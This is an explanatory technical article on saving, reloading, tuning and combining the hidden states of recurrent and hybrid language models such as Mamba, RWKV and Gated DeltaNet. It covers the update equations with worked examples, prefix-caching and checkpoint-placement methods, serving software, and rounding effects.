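# Saving, reloading and fine-tuning the hidden state of recurrent language models

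## What is the hidden state of a recurrent language model?

A recurrent language model predicts text one piece at a time and stores information about the text so far in a fixed-size array of numbers called its hidden state. The array is the same size after a whole novel as after a single sentence. Since it is an ordinary array in a computer's memory, a user can save it to a file, load it later in place of the text that produced it, or change its numbers by training while the rest of the model stays fixed. RWKV and Mamba are the best-known families of such models.

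Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model is a stack of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers for the current token into a new list for the layer above. How a layer does this depends on its weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. A model has millions or billions of them. The hidden state, however, changes with every token. It normally starts as all zeros, so the model begins every text in the same state, and anything that distinguishes a conversation about tax law from one about sailing has to come from the tokens.

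Papers use "hidden state" loosely, often for the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next for a single token. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) calls that list the residual stream and distinguishes it from the recurrent state, which compresses all the text so far.

### The recurrence

Every recurrent layer has its own state. At token number t, the layer computes

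h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input for the current token, h_(t-1) is the state after the previous token, and y_t is the output. A_t determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, B_t how it adds the input to the state, and C_t how it computes the output from the new state. Control engineers have long called equations of this form "state space models", and many papers on language models use that name or its abbreviation, SSM.

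A, B and C have a subscript t because modern recurrent models compute them afresh from each token, so the token affects how much the layer forgets. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2, a faster refinement of the original Mamba. Its A_t is a single number between 0 and 1, called the gate, which shrinks the whole old state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write this gate as e^(-cΔ_t), where c is a positive constant and Δ_t is a step size that the layer computes from the token. With c = 1, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90 per cent of the old state and a step size of 2 keeps about 14 per cent. The same Δ_t multiplies the new input, so a token that makes the layer forget more also has its own input weighted more heavily.

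Suppose the hidden state is a single number, the gate is 0.9 at every step and the input is added unchanged, so that h_t = 0.9 h_(t-1) + x_t. Starting from zero, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 give the states 1, 0.9 × 1 + 2 = 2.9 and 0.9 × 2.9 + 3 = 5.61. If someone saves 5.61 to a file, switches the machine off, then later loads the file and feeds in a 4, the new state is 0.9 × 5.61 + 4 = 9.049. An uninterrupted run over 1, 2, 3, 4 ends at the same value, because the earlier inputs affect the fourth step only through the number 5.61.

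Saving the state does not preserve the individual inputs that produced it. The state 5.61 is the sum 0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 3, in which older inputs count for less. The inputs cannot be recovered from this total, because the two inputs 2.9 and 3 also produce 5.61, as does the single input 5.61. After any of these histories, the layer continues in exactly the same way.

Real layers do this with many more numbers, but the same principle holds. In a purely recurrent model, the weights, the state and the next token determine the next prediction, which is a list of probabilities. If the software then draws a token at random from that list, the same state can still lead to different texts. Rounding also introduces a little variation. Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, found that an unmodified model's score on a set of programming problems moved by about two percentage points between runs, and attributed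 this to graphics-processor arithmetic that does not always give identical results.

### What the gated delta rule erases and writes

In current models, the state of a layer is a set of matrices, one for each of several parallel units called heads. Each matrix works somewhat like a look-up table. For every token, the layer computes a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t and adds their outer product v_t k_t^T to the matrix. To read the table, it multiplies the matrix by a query vector q_t. If the query matches one stored key and is perpendicular to all the others, the result is the matching value alone. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that there can be only as many mutually perpendicular keys as each key has dimensions. Once the text has more tokens than that, reading one value can also bring in parts of others.

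Their remedy is the gated delta rule, which several widely used models now contain:

S_t = a_t S_(t-1)(I - b_t k_t k_t^T) + b_t v_t k_t^T

S is the state matrix, I is the identity matrix, and a_t and b_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. The bracket removes a fraction b_t of the value that the table currently returns for the key k_t, without changing anything stored under keys perpendicular to k_t. The gate a_t then shrinks everything that remains, and the last term writes a fraction b_t of the new value under the same key. The layer replaces one entry and keeps the others when a_t is near 1, but it clears the whole table when a_t is near 0, which is useful when the subject changes.

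A state with two entries shows how this layer differs from Mamba-2. If the state is the single row (3, 5), the key (1, 0) returns 3 and the key (0, 1) returns 5. A new token arrives with key (1, 0) and value 7, and the layer sets a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Erasing half of the old entry gives (1.5, 5), multiplying the row by a gives (1.35, 4.5), and adding half of 7 to the first entry gives (4.85, 4.5). The first entry has moved from 3 towards 7. Mamba-2 also shrinks the row by a, but it doesn't erase the old entry before adding the new value, so the first entry becomes 0.9 × 3 + 7 = 9.7 and the row becomes (9.7, 4.5).

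Yang and colleagues compared update rules in models of 1.3 billion parameters (weights), all trained identically on 100 billion tokens. Their test hides one key-value pair in a long stretch of filler and then asks for the value. With 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, Mamba-2 returned the value 30.4 per cent of the time, a model with erasure but no gate 98.8 per cent, and Gated DeltaNet, which has both, 91.8 per cent. With 4,000 tokens of real essays as filler, the model without a gate fell to 18.6 per cent because it could not quickly clear out irrelevant material, while Mamba-2 scored 56.2 per cent and Gated DeltaNet 92.2 per cent. At 8,000 tokens of essays, twice the length of the training texts, even Gated DeltaNet, Yang and colleagues' own model, scored only 29.6 per cent. What a state retains therefore depends on the update rule and the rest of the text, as well as on how many tokens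 have followed.

*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough figure for how densely a state can store facts. The researchers trained a small two-layer model with 8,192 numbers in its state to memorise arbitrary pairs of tokens. It recalled 72.93 per cent of 256 pairs, which they convert to about 4,480 bits, or 0.547 bits for each number in the state. The task is artificial, and a model trained on ordinary language uses its state for more than memorising pairs, so the figure is better read as an order of magnitude than as a capacity that holds elsewhere.

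### The main families, and what each carries besides the state

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet use the rules above. RWKV-7, described by Peng and colleagues, uses a looser version of the delta rule. It has a separate gate for each channel of the state instead of one gate for all channels, and it can remove a value under one key while writing the new value under another. Mamba-3 keeps Mamba-2's gate but lets the state rotate as well as shrink, so the model can track, for example, whether the input so far contains an odd or even number of ones. Lahoti and colleagues found that a variant of Mamba-3 with a state size of 64 predicted text as well as Mamba-2 with a state size of 128.

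Resuming a run exactly requires saving slightly more than the matrices. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet pass the inputs through a short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it, so the layer needs those last few inputs to process the next one. RWKV-7 mixes each token's vector with the previous token's. Mamba-3 can do without the convolution, but its update also uses the previous token's input.

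| Family | What happens to the old state at each token | What a complete save also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | One gate per head shrinks all of it | The short convolution window |
| Gated DeltaNet | One gate per head shrinks all of it; the layer also erases part of the value under the current key | The short convolution window |
| RWKV-7 | Each channel has its own gate; the layer erases under one key and can write under another | The previous token's activations |
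| Mamba-3 | A gate shrinks it and a rotation turns it | The previous token's input term |

These extras are tiny compared with the matrices, and according to the equations, omitting them directly affects only the first token or first few tokens after loading. A save that omits them can therefore look correct but fail the exact test that the scalar example passes.

### The key-value cache and hybrid models

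Most large language models are transformers, which have no fixed-size state. Each attention layer stores a key and a value for every token in the key-value cache, and compares each new token's query with all the stored keys. With every token, the cache grows by one entry per attention layer, and producing the next token takes more work.

One can also save a transformer's key-value cache, and a transformer that reloads it continues just as faithfully. The cache has a separate entry for each token, though each entry may reflect earlier tokens, whereas a recurrent state combines information from all the tokens in the same numbers, so no part of the saved file corresponds to a single token.

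The cache is also better at exact recall. On six retrieval tasks with texts of up to 2,000 tokens, the transformer that Yang and colleagues trained averaged 37.0 per cent, compared with 30.6 per cent for their best purely recurrent model. Two models that combined recurrent layers with attention over a limited window scored highest, at 39.0 and 40.1 per cent. Results like these help explain why developers who adopt recurrent layers usually keep some attention. Their hybrid models either alternate the two kinds of layer, as in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, or run them in parallel, as in Falcon-H1, which uses both Mamba-2 and attention within every layer.

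A complete save of a hybrid model consists of the recurrent state, the short convolution window where there is one, and the key-value cache. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on a pair of open hybrid models, describes serving software that has to restore all of these before it can resume from a stored position. If someone saves only the recurrent state and loads it into a fresh session, the recurrent layers continue from the old text, but the attention layers have no record of it. The result may still be useful, but it is not a continuation of the same run.

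The distinction matters because the widely used open models with recurrent layers are nearly all hybrids. As of October 2026, these hybrids include both Nemotron 3.5 models, with 120 and 30 billion parameters, and the Qwen models NVIDIA compares them with, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is very probably a hybrid too, because vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has a routine for storing recurrent states that engineers first wrote for Kimi K3. The purely recurrent models available for study are much smaller. Peng and colleagues released RWKV-7 in sizes from 0.19 to 2.9 billion parameters, and the pure Mamba models that Wang and Reid examined have between 1.5 and 2.8 billion. The cleanest experiments on saved states therefore come from small models, and applying their results to the large hybrids requires a further inference.

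### How large is a state?

Young reports that each of Qwen3.5-4B's 24 recurrent layers has 32 heads, and each head has a 128 × 128 matrix of numbers. One layer therefore holds 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 numbers, and all 24 hold 12,582,912. At four bytes per number, the file takes up about 50.3 MB (Young's figure of about 48 MB uses binary megabytes). At two bytes per number, it would be half that size.

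A prompt of a thousand English words takes up about 6 kilobytes as a text file. The state that the model computes from it is about eight thousand times larger, and would be the same size for a prompt of ten words. The state is a very inefficient way to store text, but reloading it saves computation because the model does not have to process the prompt again.

The size of the hidden state is only loosely related to the number of weights. The states of Qwen3.5-9B and the 4B model each contain 12.6 million numbers, and those of the 0.8B and 2B models each contain 4.7 million. Falcon-H1-7B has more recurrent layers, and its state contains 34.6 million numbers, which take up about 138 MB at four bytes each. A complete save of a hybrid model also includes the key-value cache. NVIDIA reports that one stored page of Mamba-2 state takes up at least as many bytes as about 4,000 tokens of key-value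 cache, so the recurrent state makes up most of the save in a short conversation, and the cache becomes larger only when the text is long.

### Computed states and tuned states

All the states described so far are computed, meaning that they came from running a model over text. Anyone who has the same model and text can run the model again and get the same numbers, up to rounding. A computed state may be hard to interpret, but a person can read the text that produced it.

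A developer can also put numbers into the state by training its starting values. These are zero only by convention. Peng and colleagues define the initial state as zero, and Young notes that Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 have the same default, but the recurrence doesn't require it. If the scalar example starts from 10 instead of 0, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 lead to 12.9 instead of 5.61, because 72.9% of the 10 remains after three steps. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains weights, can adjust the starting values until the model gives better answers on a set of examples, while every weight stays fixed. The result is a tuned state. Young made one for Qwen3.5-4B from about 48 correct solutions to programming problems.

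A tuned state has the same shape as a computed one and is saved and loaded the same way. But no known text produces it, and in some cases one can show that no short text could. Each token in a Gated DeltaNet layer adds one outer product to the state matrix, so a matrix that starts at zero has rank at most n after n tokens. After a 15-token prompt, for example, each 128 by 128 matrix has rank at most 15. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit and can produce a starting matrix of rank 128, which no prompt shorter than 128 tokens could produce. We can't tell from the equations whether some longer text would come close to it.

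A state can also be both tuned and computed. If a user loads a tuned state, talks to the model and saves the result, the new file holds a state computed from the tuned one. Reproducing it takes both the original tuned file and the text of the conversation, because replaying the text from a state of zeros will not give the same result.

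## How can a saved state stand in for a prompt?

Many requests to a language model begin with the same text. A company's chatbot starts every conversation with the same system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's first message), and a lawyer may ask twenty questions about one contract. Normally the model processes the shared text again each time. Prefix caching avoids this by processing the text once, saving the computed state and starting later requests from that state.

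The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model over the shared text, beginning from the usual state of zeros, and stop after the last token.
2. Copy the state matrices of every recurrent layer, along with small extras such as the convolution window. For a hybrid model, copy the key-value cache as well.
3. Store the copy with a record of the exact model, the number format and the text it covers.
4. When a new request begins with this text, load a fresh copy and process only the tokens that follow.

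Each request needs its own copy of the saved state because the model overwrites its state at every token, so two conversations sharing a copy would corrupt each other. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, copies a shared state into a private slot before the request changes anything, according to *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) by LMSYS, the organisation that hosts SGLang.

### What it saves and what it costs

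A checkpoint is a state saved at some position in a text. In *FrontierReplay*, Wang and Wang (2026) measured checkpoint size and processing time per prompt token for five hybrid models on an NVIDIA A800 GPU. The last column below estimates the time for a 10,000-token prompt as 10,000 times the time per token. The actual time is probably somewhat higher, because attention takes more computation per token as the text grows.

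| Model | Size of one checkpoint | Time to process 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.1 MiB | 0.2 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.1 MiB | 0.5 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 146.8 MiB | 2.0 s |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 66.9 MiB | 0.3 s |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 146.1 MiB | 2.4 s |

A service that begins 1,000 requests a day with a 10,000-token prompt would save about nine minutes of processor time a day with Qwen3.5-9B, and about 40 minutes with Falcon-H1-34B. Users would notice a shorter wait before the reply starts, but generating the reply would take as much processor time as before.

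The sizes agree with the counts in the previous section. Qwen3.5-9B's 12.6 million numbers take up 48 MiB (binary megabytes) at four bytes each, which leaves about 1.1 MiB for the convolution windows. Falcon-H1-7B's 34.6 million numbers fit into 66.9 MiB only if each takes two bytes, so the server must have stored that state in a 16-bit format.

Files of this size are easy to store on disk, but space is scarce in the graphics processor's memory, from which a server can load them fastest. Wang and Wang gave their cache 32 GiB, and the part set aside for checkpoints held only 105 to 208. Up to 32 simultaneous requests also needed working states.

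### Why a state works only where it was saved

In an example from *HiState* (2026), a server has processed tokens 0 to 7 of a text and saved the result, and a new request shares only tokens 0 to 5. The server can drop the key-value entries for tokens 6 and 7 and reuse the rest. But the recurrent state after token 7 already mixes in those two tokens, and the server cannot turn it back into the state after token 5. Unless it saved an earlier checkpoint, it has to process tokens 0 to 5 again, even though it still has their key-value entries.

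In simple cases one can reverse the update. In the scalar example with a gate of 0.9, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 led to the state 5.61. Someone who knows that the last input was 3 can subtract it and divide by 0.9 to recover the previous state, 2.9. In a real layer, the server would need to keep the gate, key and value of every token, and rounding would still soon make the recovered state inaccurate. If ten tokens in a row each keep 14 per cent of the old state, only a few billionths of it remain. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, so dividing by the gates would return mostly rounding error.

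The restriction has caused problems in software written for transformers. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, has a function that removes the end of a stored text. The contributor BlisteringViola explained in a proposed fix that this function always returns failure for models with recurrent layers. The server then cleared everything it had stored, including any checkpoint it had just restored, and processed the full prompt again for every request, no matter how much of the text was unchanged.

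### Where to place checkpoints

A server therefore has to save states in advance, at positions from which later requests are likely to continue. Saving one every few tokens fills the memory. In *Marconi*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated the memory use for a hybrid model of 7 billion parameters with 24 recurrent and 4 attention layers. With a checkpoint every 16 tokens, one text of 10,000 tokens takes up 17.4 GB, 3.3 times as much as in a transformer of the same size. Most of these saved states are never reused. In one of their experiments, with a checkpoint every 32 tokens, later requests reused the key-value entries of 25.0 per cent of the blocks but only 0.4 per cent of the recurrent states.

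*Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (Shirokikh and Nikolenko, 2026) treats checkpoint placement as an optimisation problem. A text has N tokens, the server can store M checkpoints, and each new request matches the text up to some depth. The server resumes from the last checkpoint before that depth and reprocesses the tokens in between. If every depth is equally likely, even spacing is optimal, and the server reprocesses about N / (2(M + 1)) tokens on average. With nine checkpoints in a text of 10,000 tokens, it reprocesses about 500 tokens on average and 1,000 at worst.

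Real requests tend to diverge at particular places. Suppose that 80 per cent of requests leave a 10,000-token text at token 2,000, where the system prompt ends, and the other 20 per cent leave it at token 9,000. A single checkpoint in the middle, at 5,000, leaves an average of 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 2,400 tokens to reprocess. Moving it to 2,000 reduces this to 0.2 × 7,000 = 1,400. For any such distribution, Shirokikh and Nikolenko find the best positions with the recurrence

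D(m, j) = min over s of [ D(m-1, s-1) + w(s, j) ]

D(m, j) is the minimum expected computation needed to serve requests that diverge within the first j tokens, using m checkpoints. The last of these checkpoints is at position s, and w(s, j) is the expected computation needed to reprocess tokens from s for requests that diverge between s and j. A server can compute D in the background from a histogram of past requests.

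This method did at least as well as the best simple rule on two sets of requests, and usually needed far fewer checkpoints. One set had several questions about each article, and the other combined real system prompts with user queries. The timing experiments ran a representative group of layers on one consumer graphics card, so they are weak evidence of how fast a full server would be. In ordinary chat the method has no advantage, because each turn continues from the end of the previous one and the server only needs the latest state.

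### Marconi's rules and results

Pan and colleagues designed Marconi as the first prefix cache for hybrid models. It saves at most two states per request. One is the state after the last generated token, because a conversation normally continues from there. The other is the state at the end of text that many separate requests share, such as a system prompt. To find shared text, Marconi keeps past requests in a radix tree, where texts with the same beginning share a branch. Before processing a new prompt, it provisionally inserts the prompt into the tree. If this splits an existing branch, the prompt matches an earlier request up to that point and then diverges, so Marconi saves a state there. Marconi can therefore reuse the state for a shared prompt only from the third request onward, because it finds where the shared part ends during the second.

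Saving a state partway through a prompt takes some extra work. Many recurrent models process a prompt in chunks and compute the state at the end of each. If the target is token 80 and the chunks are 32 tokens long, Marconi can save the state at token 64 instead. For models that don't use chunks, it runs the prompt in two passes, first the 80 tokens and then the rest.

When the cache is full, Marconi removes the entry with the lowest score:

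score = recency + α × (computation saved per byte)

A recurrent state stays the same size however long the text behind it is, so reusing it saves more computation per byte for longer texts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reusing a recurrent layer's state saves about 200,000 arithmetic operations per byte for a text of 1,000 tokens and 2 million for one of 10,000. An attention layer's key-value entries grow with the text, so reusing them saves only about 9,200 and 18,200 operations per byte. The score therefore favours long texts. Marconi starts with α = 0, so that only recency counts, then replays a sample of recorded requests with different values of α and adopts the one with the highest hit rate.

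The hit rate is the share of input tokens that the cache saves the model from processing. Pan and colleagues compared Marconi with a version of vLLM that saved a state every 32 tokens. Marconi's hit rate was on average 4.5 times as high on one set of chats, 7.3 times as high on another and 34.4 times as high on sessions of a coding agent. vLLM did not support prefix caching for hybrids at the time, so the researchers wrote the extension themselves. The largest ratio mainly shows how quickly frequent checkpoints displace useful ones. They also compared Marconi with a version of SGLang that used the same rule for saving states but evicted them by recency alone, which is a better test of Marconi's scoring formula. On one trace from the coding agent, the SGLang version had a hit rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent for Marconi.

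The 95th percentile of the time to first token, which one request in twenty exceeds, also fell. It was up to 71.1 per cent (103.3 milliseconds) lower than with the extended vLLM on the ShareGPT chats, and up to 46.8 per cent (617.0 milliseconds) lower for the coding agent. The 71.1 per cent and the 617 milliseconds appear together in the paper's abstract, although they come from different workloads. The benefit of the scoring formula also depended on cache size. Of the five sizes tested, from 60 to 140 GB, the formula raised the hit rate by 68.3 per cent at the middle one but by only 10.0 per cent at the largest, where less had to be evicted.

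Wang and Wang's later measurements support Marconi's choice of positions. They found that 79 to 100 per cent of the reusable tokens belonged to prefixes that ended at the boundary of an earlier turn, and at most 8 per cent to prefixes that ended at a branch point no previous request had revealed. The measurements covered chats, agent sessions, questions about documents, and tree search, in which a model explores several continuations of a solution.

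### Current serving software

vLLM now supports hybrids, and by default it saves their states on a regular grid. The spacing depends on the model. LMCache's *Hybrid Attention Models*, the documentation of a storage system that works with vLLM, explains that vLLM uses one block size for all layers and makes it large enough for a block of attention entries to take up at least as many bytes as a recurrent state. This gives 544 tokens for Qwen3.5-0.8B, 784 for Qwen3.6-27B and 768 for Kimi K3. For Falcon-H1-7B, Wang and Wang report 1,568 tokens, so a request that shares 1,500 tokens with an earlier one saves no computation at all. Across their workloads the grid missed 2 to 8 per cent of the reusable tokens with Qwen3.5-9B and 6 to 20 per cent with Falcon-H1-7B.

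Saving a state in the middle of a prompt used to require interrupting the model. A forward pass, one run of the model over a batch of tokens, normally leaves only the state after its last token, so the server had to end the pass at the chosen point and begin another for the remainder. Wang and Wang found that these cuts increased the number of prompt-processing steps by a factor of 1.44 to 1.86 on chat, agent and tree-search workloads, and by 1.05 to 1.09 on questions about documents. On a busy server, the extra steps can outweigh the savings from placing checkpoints more finely.

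The Nemotron 3.5 report of October 2026 describes a way to avoid the cut. A Mamba-2 layer already computes intermediate states at the ends of its chunks. NVIDIA's engineers adapted code written for Kimi K3 so that one chunk ends exactly at the cache boundary. The software saves the state and the convolution window from that point to the cache, while the same forward pass continues to the end of the prompt.

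NVIDIA also saves checkpoints at prefixes that several requests share, and can add one close to the point where generation resumes. The checkpoint near the resumption point helps with speculative decoding, in which a small drafting component proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The drafter needs an intermediate result for the last cached token, but the cache does not store that result. With only the regularly spaced checkpoints, the main model may have to reprocess a whole block to obtain it, while a nearby checkpoint can reduce this to 16 tokens.

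Wang and Wang instead let the forward pass run uncut, record the inputs to the recurrent layers over a short stretch, and then recompute only the state updates up to the desired position. This skips attention and all the other layers, so each token takes between 5.8 and 36.9 times less work than in an ordinary pass. Another system, SuffixReplay, avoids cutting the pass by rebuilding an approximate state from the last few hundred tokens each time a new request matches earlier text. Wang and Wang found that it was about as fast as their method on chats and agent sessions but slower by a factor of 1.10 to 1.54 at high load. It also lost 13 to 17 per cent of task accuracy on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens.

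SGLang also uses a radix tree. It follows the tree as far as the new prompt matches, then resumes from the deepest point where it has all the saved data the model needs, including a recurrent checkpoint. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) describes separate eviction rules for recurrent states and key-value entries. The server can remove a recurrent state from anywhere in the tree, but it must remove key-value entries starting from the ends of branches, because every later position depends on the earlier entries.

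Old checkpoints can move to slower storage. LMSYS tested this on the hybrid model Inkling-Small with 64 simultaneous clients and 30 rounds of conversation. When the server used system memory and a 500 GiB external store as well as GPU memory, its cache hit rate was 96.8 per cent in the final round. It handled 67,100 input tokens per second, including those it could skip, compared with 15,500 with GPU memory alone.

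On personal computers, llama.cpp can save checkpoints for recurrent and hybrid models as well. The contributor ddh0 (2025) proposed this change, which extends an existing feature for models with limited attention windows.

### State files in hobbyist tools

All these serving systems still receive the text. LMSYS notes that every turn of a conversation supplies its complete prompt, which the server uses to find the matching state. The saved state only spares the server from processing the same text again. When a hobbyist loads a state file by hand, the file replaces the text as well, so a document or a set of instructions can influence the model from the start of a conversation without appearing in the prompt.

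Loading a saved state is a normal way to use the model in the RWKV community. RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* explains how to train a state file and "mount" it in RWKV Runner or Ai00, two programs for running RWKV models. The user starts the matching model and selects the file, which the program then uses as the starting state. A separate script can merge the file into the model's weights file, but the tutorial recommends mounting, which also lets users share small state files with others who already have the model. The tutorial covers tuned states, but a computed state could be loaded in the same way.

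llama.cpp can write the stored data for a single conversation to disk and read it back later. The change that introduced this, *llama : save and restore kv cache for single seq id*, added version tags to the files and type checks on loading.

Loading a file sets the whole state, so loading a second file replaces the state loaded from the first. Using both would require another step, such as averaging them.

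### What breaks a saved state

The RWKV tutorial requires using a state file with the same model that produced it. Sometimes the software can detect a mismatch from the state's shape. For example, RWKV's models of 0.4 and 1.5 billion parameters both have 24 layers, but their layers are 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. However, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B have saved states of the same size, as do two successive releases of one model if only the weights have changed. The file may then load without an error, but the numbers will have a different effect under the new weights than under the weights that produced them. Storing a hash of the weights with the state would allow the software to detect this mismatch.

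The number format also matters, because converting a 32-bit state to 16 bits discards digits and produces only an approximate copy. NVIDIA keeps Nemotron 3.5 Super's states in a 16-bit format in one of its deployments, and evaluated the smaller Lightning model with 32-bit states. Servers that use the same format may still be unable to share states. LMCache stores each state as a block of bytes without interpreting it, and warns users not to share entries between servers that use different attention routines or internal block sizes.

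A save that lacks the convolution window or the key-value cache also causes errors, and software designed for transformers can easily miss one of them. According to vLLM (2026), the component that moves a conversation between machines was originally written for a single, uniform cache format, and the developers had to add separate handling for recurrent states and convolution windows.

A file can also contain every part and still hold the wrong state. *Fix Mamba prefix caching corruption with chunked prefill* (Josephasafg, 2026) reports such a fault in vLLM. The server could split a long prompt into pieces that ended partway through a cache block, for example pieces of 1,800 and 1,100 tokens when each block held 2,048. vLLM could then store a block's state before the model had reached the end of the block, and later requests that loaded this state produced incorrect output.

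### Restoring a state and recomputing it

Restoring an intact copy of the state returns exactly the same bits. Recomputing the state from the text may not, because a computer rounds after every addition and the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. On graphics processors, the order often depends on how many tokens and requests are being processed together.

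Under controlled conditions, the differences between resumed and uninterrupted runs can disappear. Shirokikh and Nikolenko found that runs resumed from a checkpoint gave the same outputs as full runs on all their datasets. Wang and Wang's recomputed states matched those from an uninterrupted pass bit for bit. But LMCache warns that cached and fresh runs of a Gated DeltaNet hybrid may not match exactly, because the results of the available routines can depend on how requests are grouped. A fresh run processes the prompt and the question together, while a cached run processes only the question, so the arithmetic can differ slightly even if the saved state is a perfect copy. LMCache advises users to compare benchmark scores instead of individual tokens.

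The clearest measurements of such differences come from attention models. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) tested one on NVIDIA GH200 processors in bf16, a common 16-bit format. Repeating a run in the same process gave bit-identical results at only 30 per cent of positions. The predictions were still very close, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, where zero means identical probabilities. The researchers traced the variation to one attention routine, and with that routine switched off, repeated runs matched everywhere. Separately, they generated texts in batches and then one at a time. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but produced the same text in only 20 of 32 cases.

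Small differences in probability can change a whole text when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs in two 16-bit formats and reports that a token's score typically differs by about 0.026 at the steps where its proposed correction applies. A shift of that size changes the odds between two tokens by less than 3 per cent. But if it reverses their order, the model continues from a different token, and the two texts can diverge from there.

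These figures may not apply to recurrent states. The gate shrinks an old rounding error along with the rest of the old state, but the model can add a new error each time it writes the state. NVIDIA's software writes the state less often by keeping a checkpoint and a short buffer of recent inputs, from which it can reconstruct the current state. In NVIDIA's tests the buffer covered 16 steps, so the software rounded the stored state once per buffer instead of at every token. Anyone who checks a state file by replaying the text will need to allow for such differences, unless they can also reproduce the original software, hardware and grouping of requests.

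## Can saved states be retrieved, averaged or joined?

Using two state files at once requires combining them into one. The arithmetic is easy, but the model may not be able to use the result, because there may be no text that would have produced it. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) built a library of states and tried retrieving, averaging and joining them. Most later work on the subject refers to their paper.

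### A library of skills

The experiments used Mamba-2.8B, a purely recurrent model with 64 layers, and six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital or translating an English word into French. Each saved state came from running the model over 32 worked examples of one task. The library for the retrieval test held ten of these states per task.

To find the right state for a new problem, they ran the model over a few fresh examples and compared the resulting state with every state in the library using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrays point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They compared only the states of layer 32, because the middle layers distinguished the tasks most reliably. After two examples, the nearest library state was reliably one for the right task, and for some tasks one example was enough.

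The comparison may detect the words used in a task rather than the rule behind it. When Pióro and colleagues shuffled the answers so that there was no rule to learn, the states for each task still formed clusters. Two states may be similar simply because both contain country names.

For the averaging test, the researchers split 32 examples into equal groups, ran the model over each group separately and averaged the resulting states. Averaging 32 states made from one example each worked poorly, but averaging eight states made from four examples each matched or slightly beat a single pass over all 32 examples. Averaging the state from a few new examples with the nearest state in the library also improved performance, especially when there were very few new examples. In both tests, the states being averaged normally came from the same task, so they carried much the same information.

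Pióro and colleagues also mixed states from two different tasks. One state came from the sequence "one", "two" and so on up to "fourteen", and the other from English–French translation. Starting from a weighted average of the two, the model continued with "quinze", French for fifteen. They present this as an anecdote. It needed suitable weights, and they have no statistics on how often such mixtures work. Later studies have mostly combined documents and tested whether the model can use the facts in them, so they don't show whether one state can hold two skills or two sets of instructions.

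### The joining rule

An average ignores the order of the texts. For two consecutive parts of one text, there is a rule that takes order into account. Suppose that the first part ends at token k and the second at token t. Applying the layer's recurrence, h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t, repeatedly from token k + 1 onward gives

h_t = (A_t A_(t-1) ... A_(k+1)) h_k + s

Here s is the sum of the terms that come from the second part's inputs. If h_k were zero, only s would remain, so s is the state the layer reaches when it reads the second part alone. The state after the whole text is therefore the first part's state, multiplied by all the second part's gates, plus s.

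In the scalar example with a gate of 0.9, the inputs 1 and 2 produce the state 2.9, and the input 3 alone produces the state 3. Joining these states gives 2.9 × 0.9 + 3 = 5.61, the same as an uninterrupted run. Splitting after the first input gives the same result. The inputs 2 and 3 alone produce 4.8, and joining this to the first state, 1, gives 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 4.8 = 5.61. Averaging 2.9 and 3 gives 2.95, which does not match the uninterrupted run.

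Joining states later requires saving the product of the gates along with each state. Pióro and colleagues point out that software for training these models already computes this product. Their printed formula numbers the gates from 1 to t − k, which is correct only if the count restarts at the beginning of the second part.

The gated delta rule works the same way, except that each token multiplies the old state by the matrix a_t(I - b_t k_t k_t^T) instead of a single number. In the earlier two-entry example, the old row was (3, 5) and the new token had a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Its matrix multiplies the first entry by 0.45 and the second by 0.9, which gives (1.35, 4.5). From a zero state, the token would produce (3.5, 0). Adding the two rows gives (4.85, 4.5), as before.

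### Why joining is only approximate in a stack

The derivation assumes that the second part's inputs and gates are the same whether or not the model has read the first part. This holds in the bottom layer, whose inputs are the tokens. In an uninterrupted run, a higher layer's inputs depend on the first part because they come from the layer below.

An example with two scalar layers shows the error. Both layers have a gate of 0.9, and the second takes the first layer's state as its input. In a full run over 1, 2, 3, the first layer outputs 1, 2.9 and 5.61, and the second layer ends at 9.03. If the model reads 1 and 2 separately from 3, the second layer's two states are 3.8 and 3, and joining them gives 0.9 × 3.8 + 3 = 6.42. The missing 2.61 is what the first layer would have carried over from 1 and 2 and passed to the second layer while reading the 3. In a real model, the higher layers also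 compute their gates from the lower layers' outputs, so the gates are slightly wrong as well.

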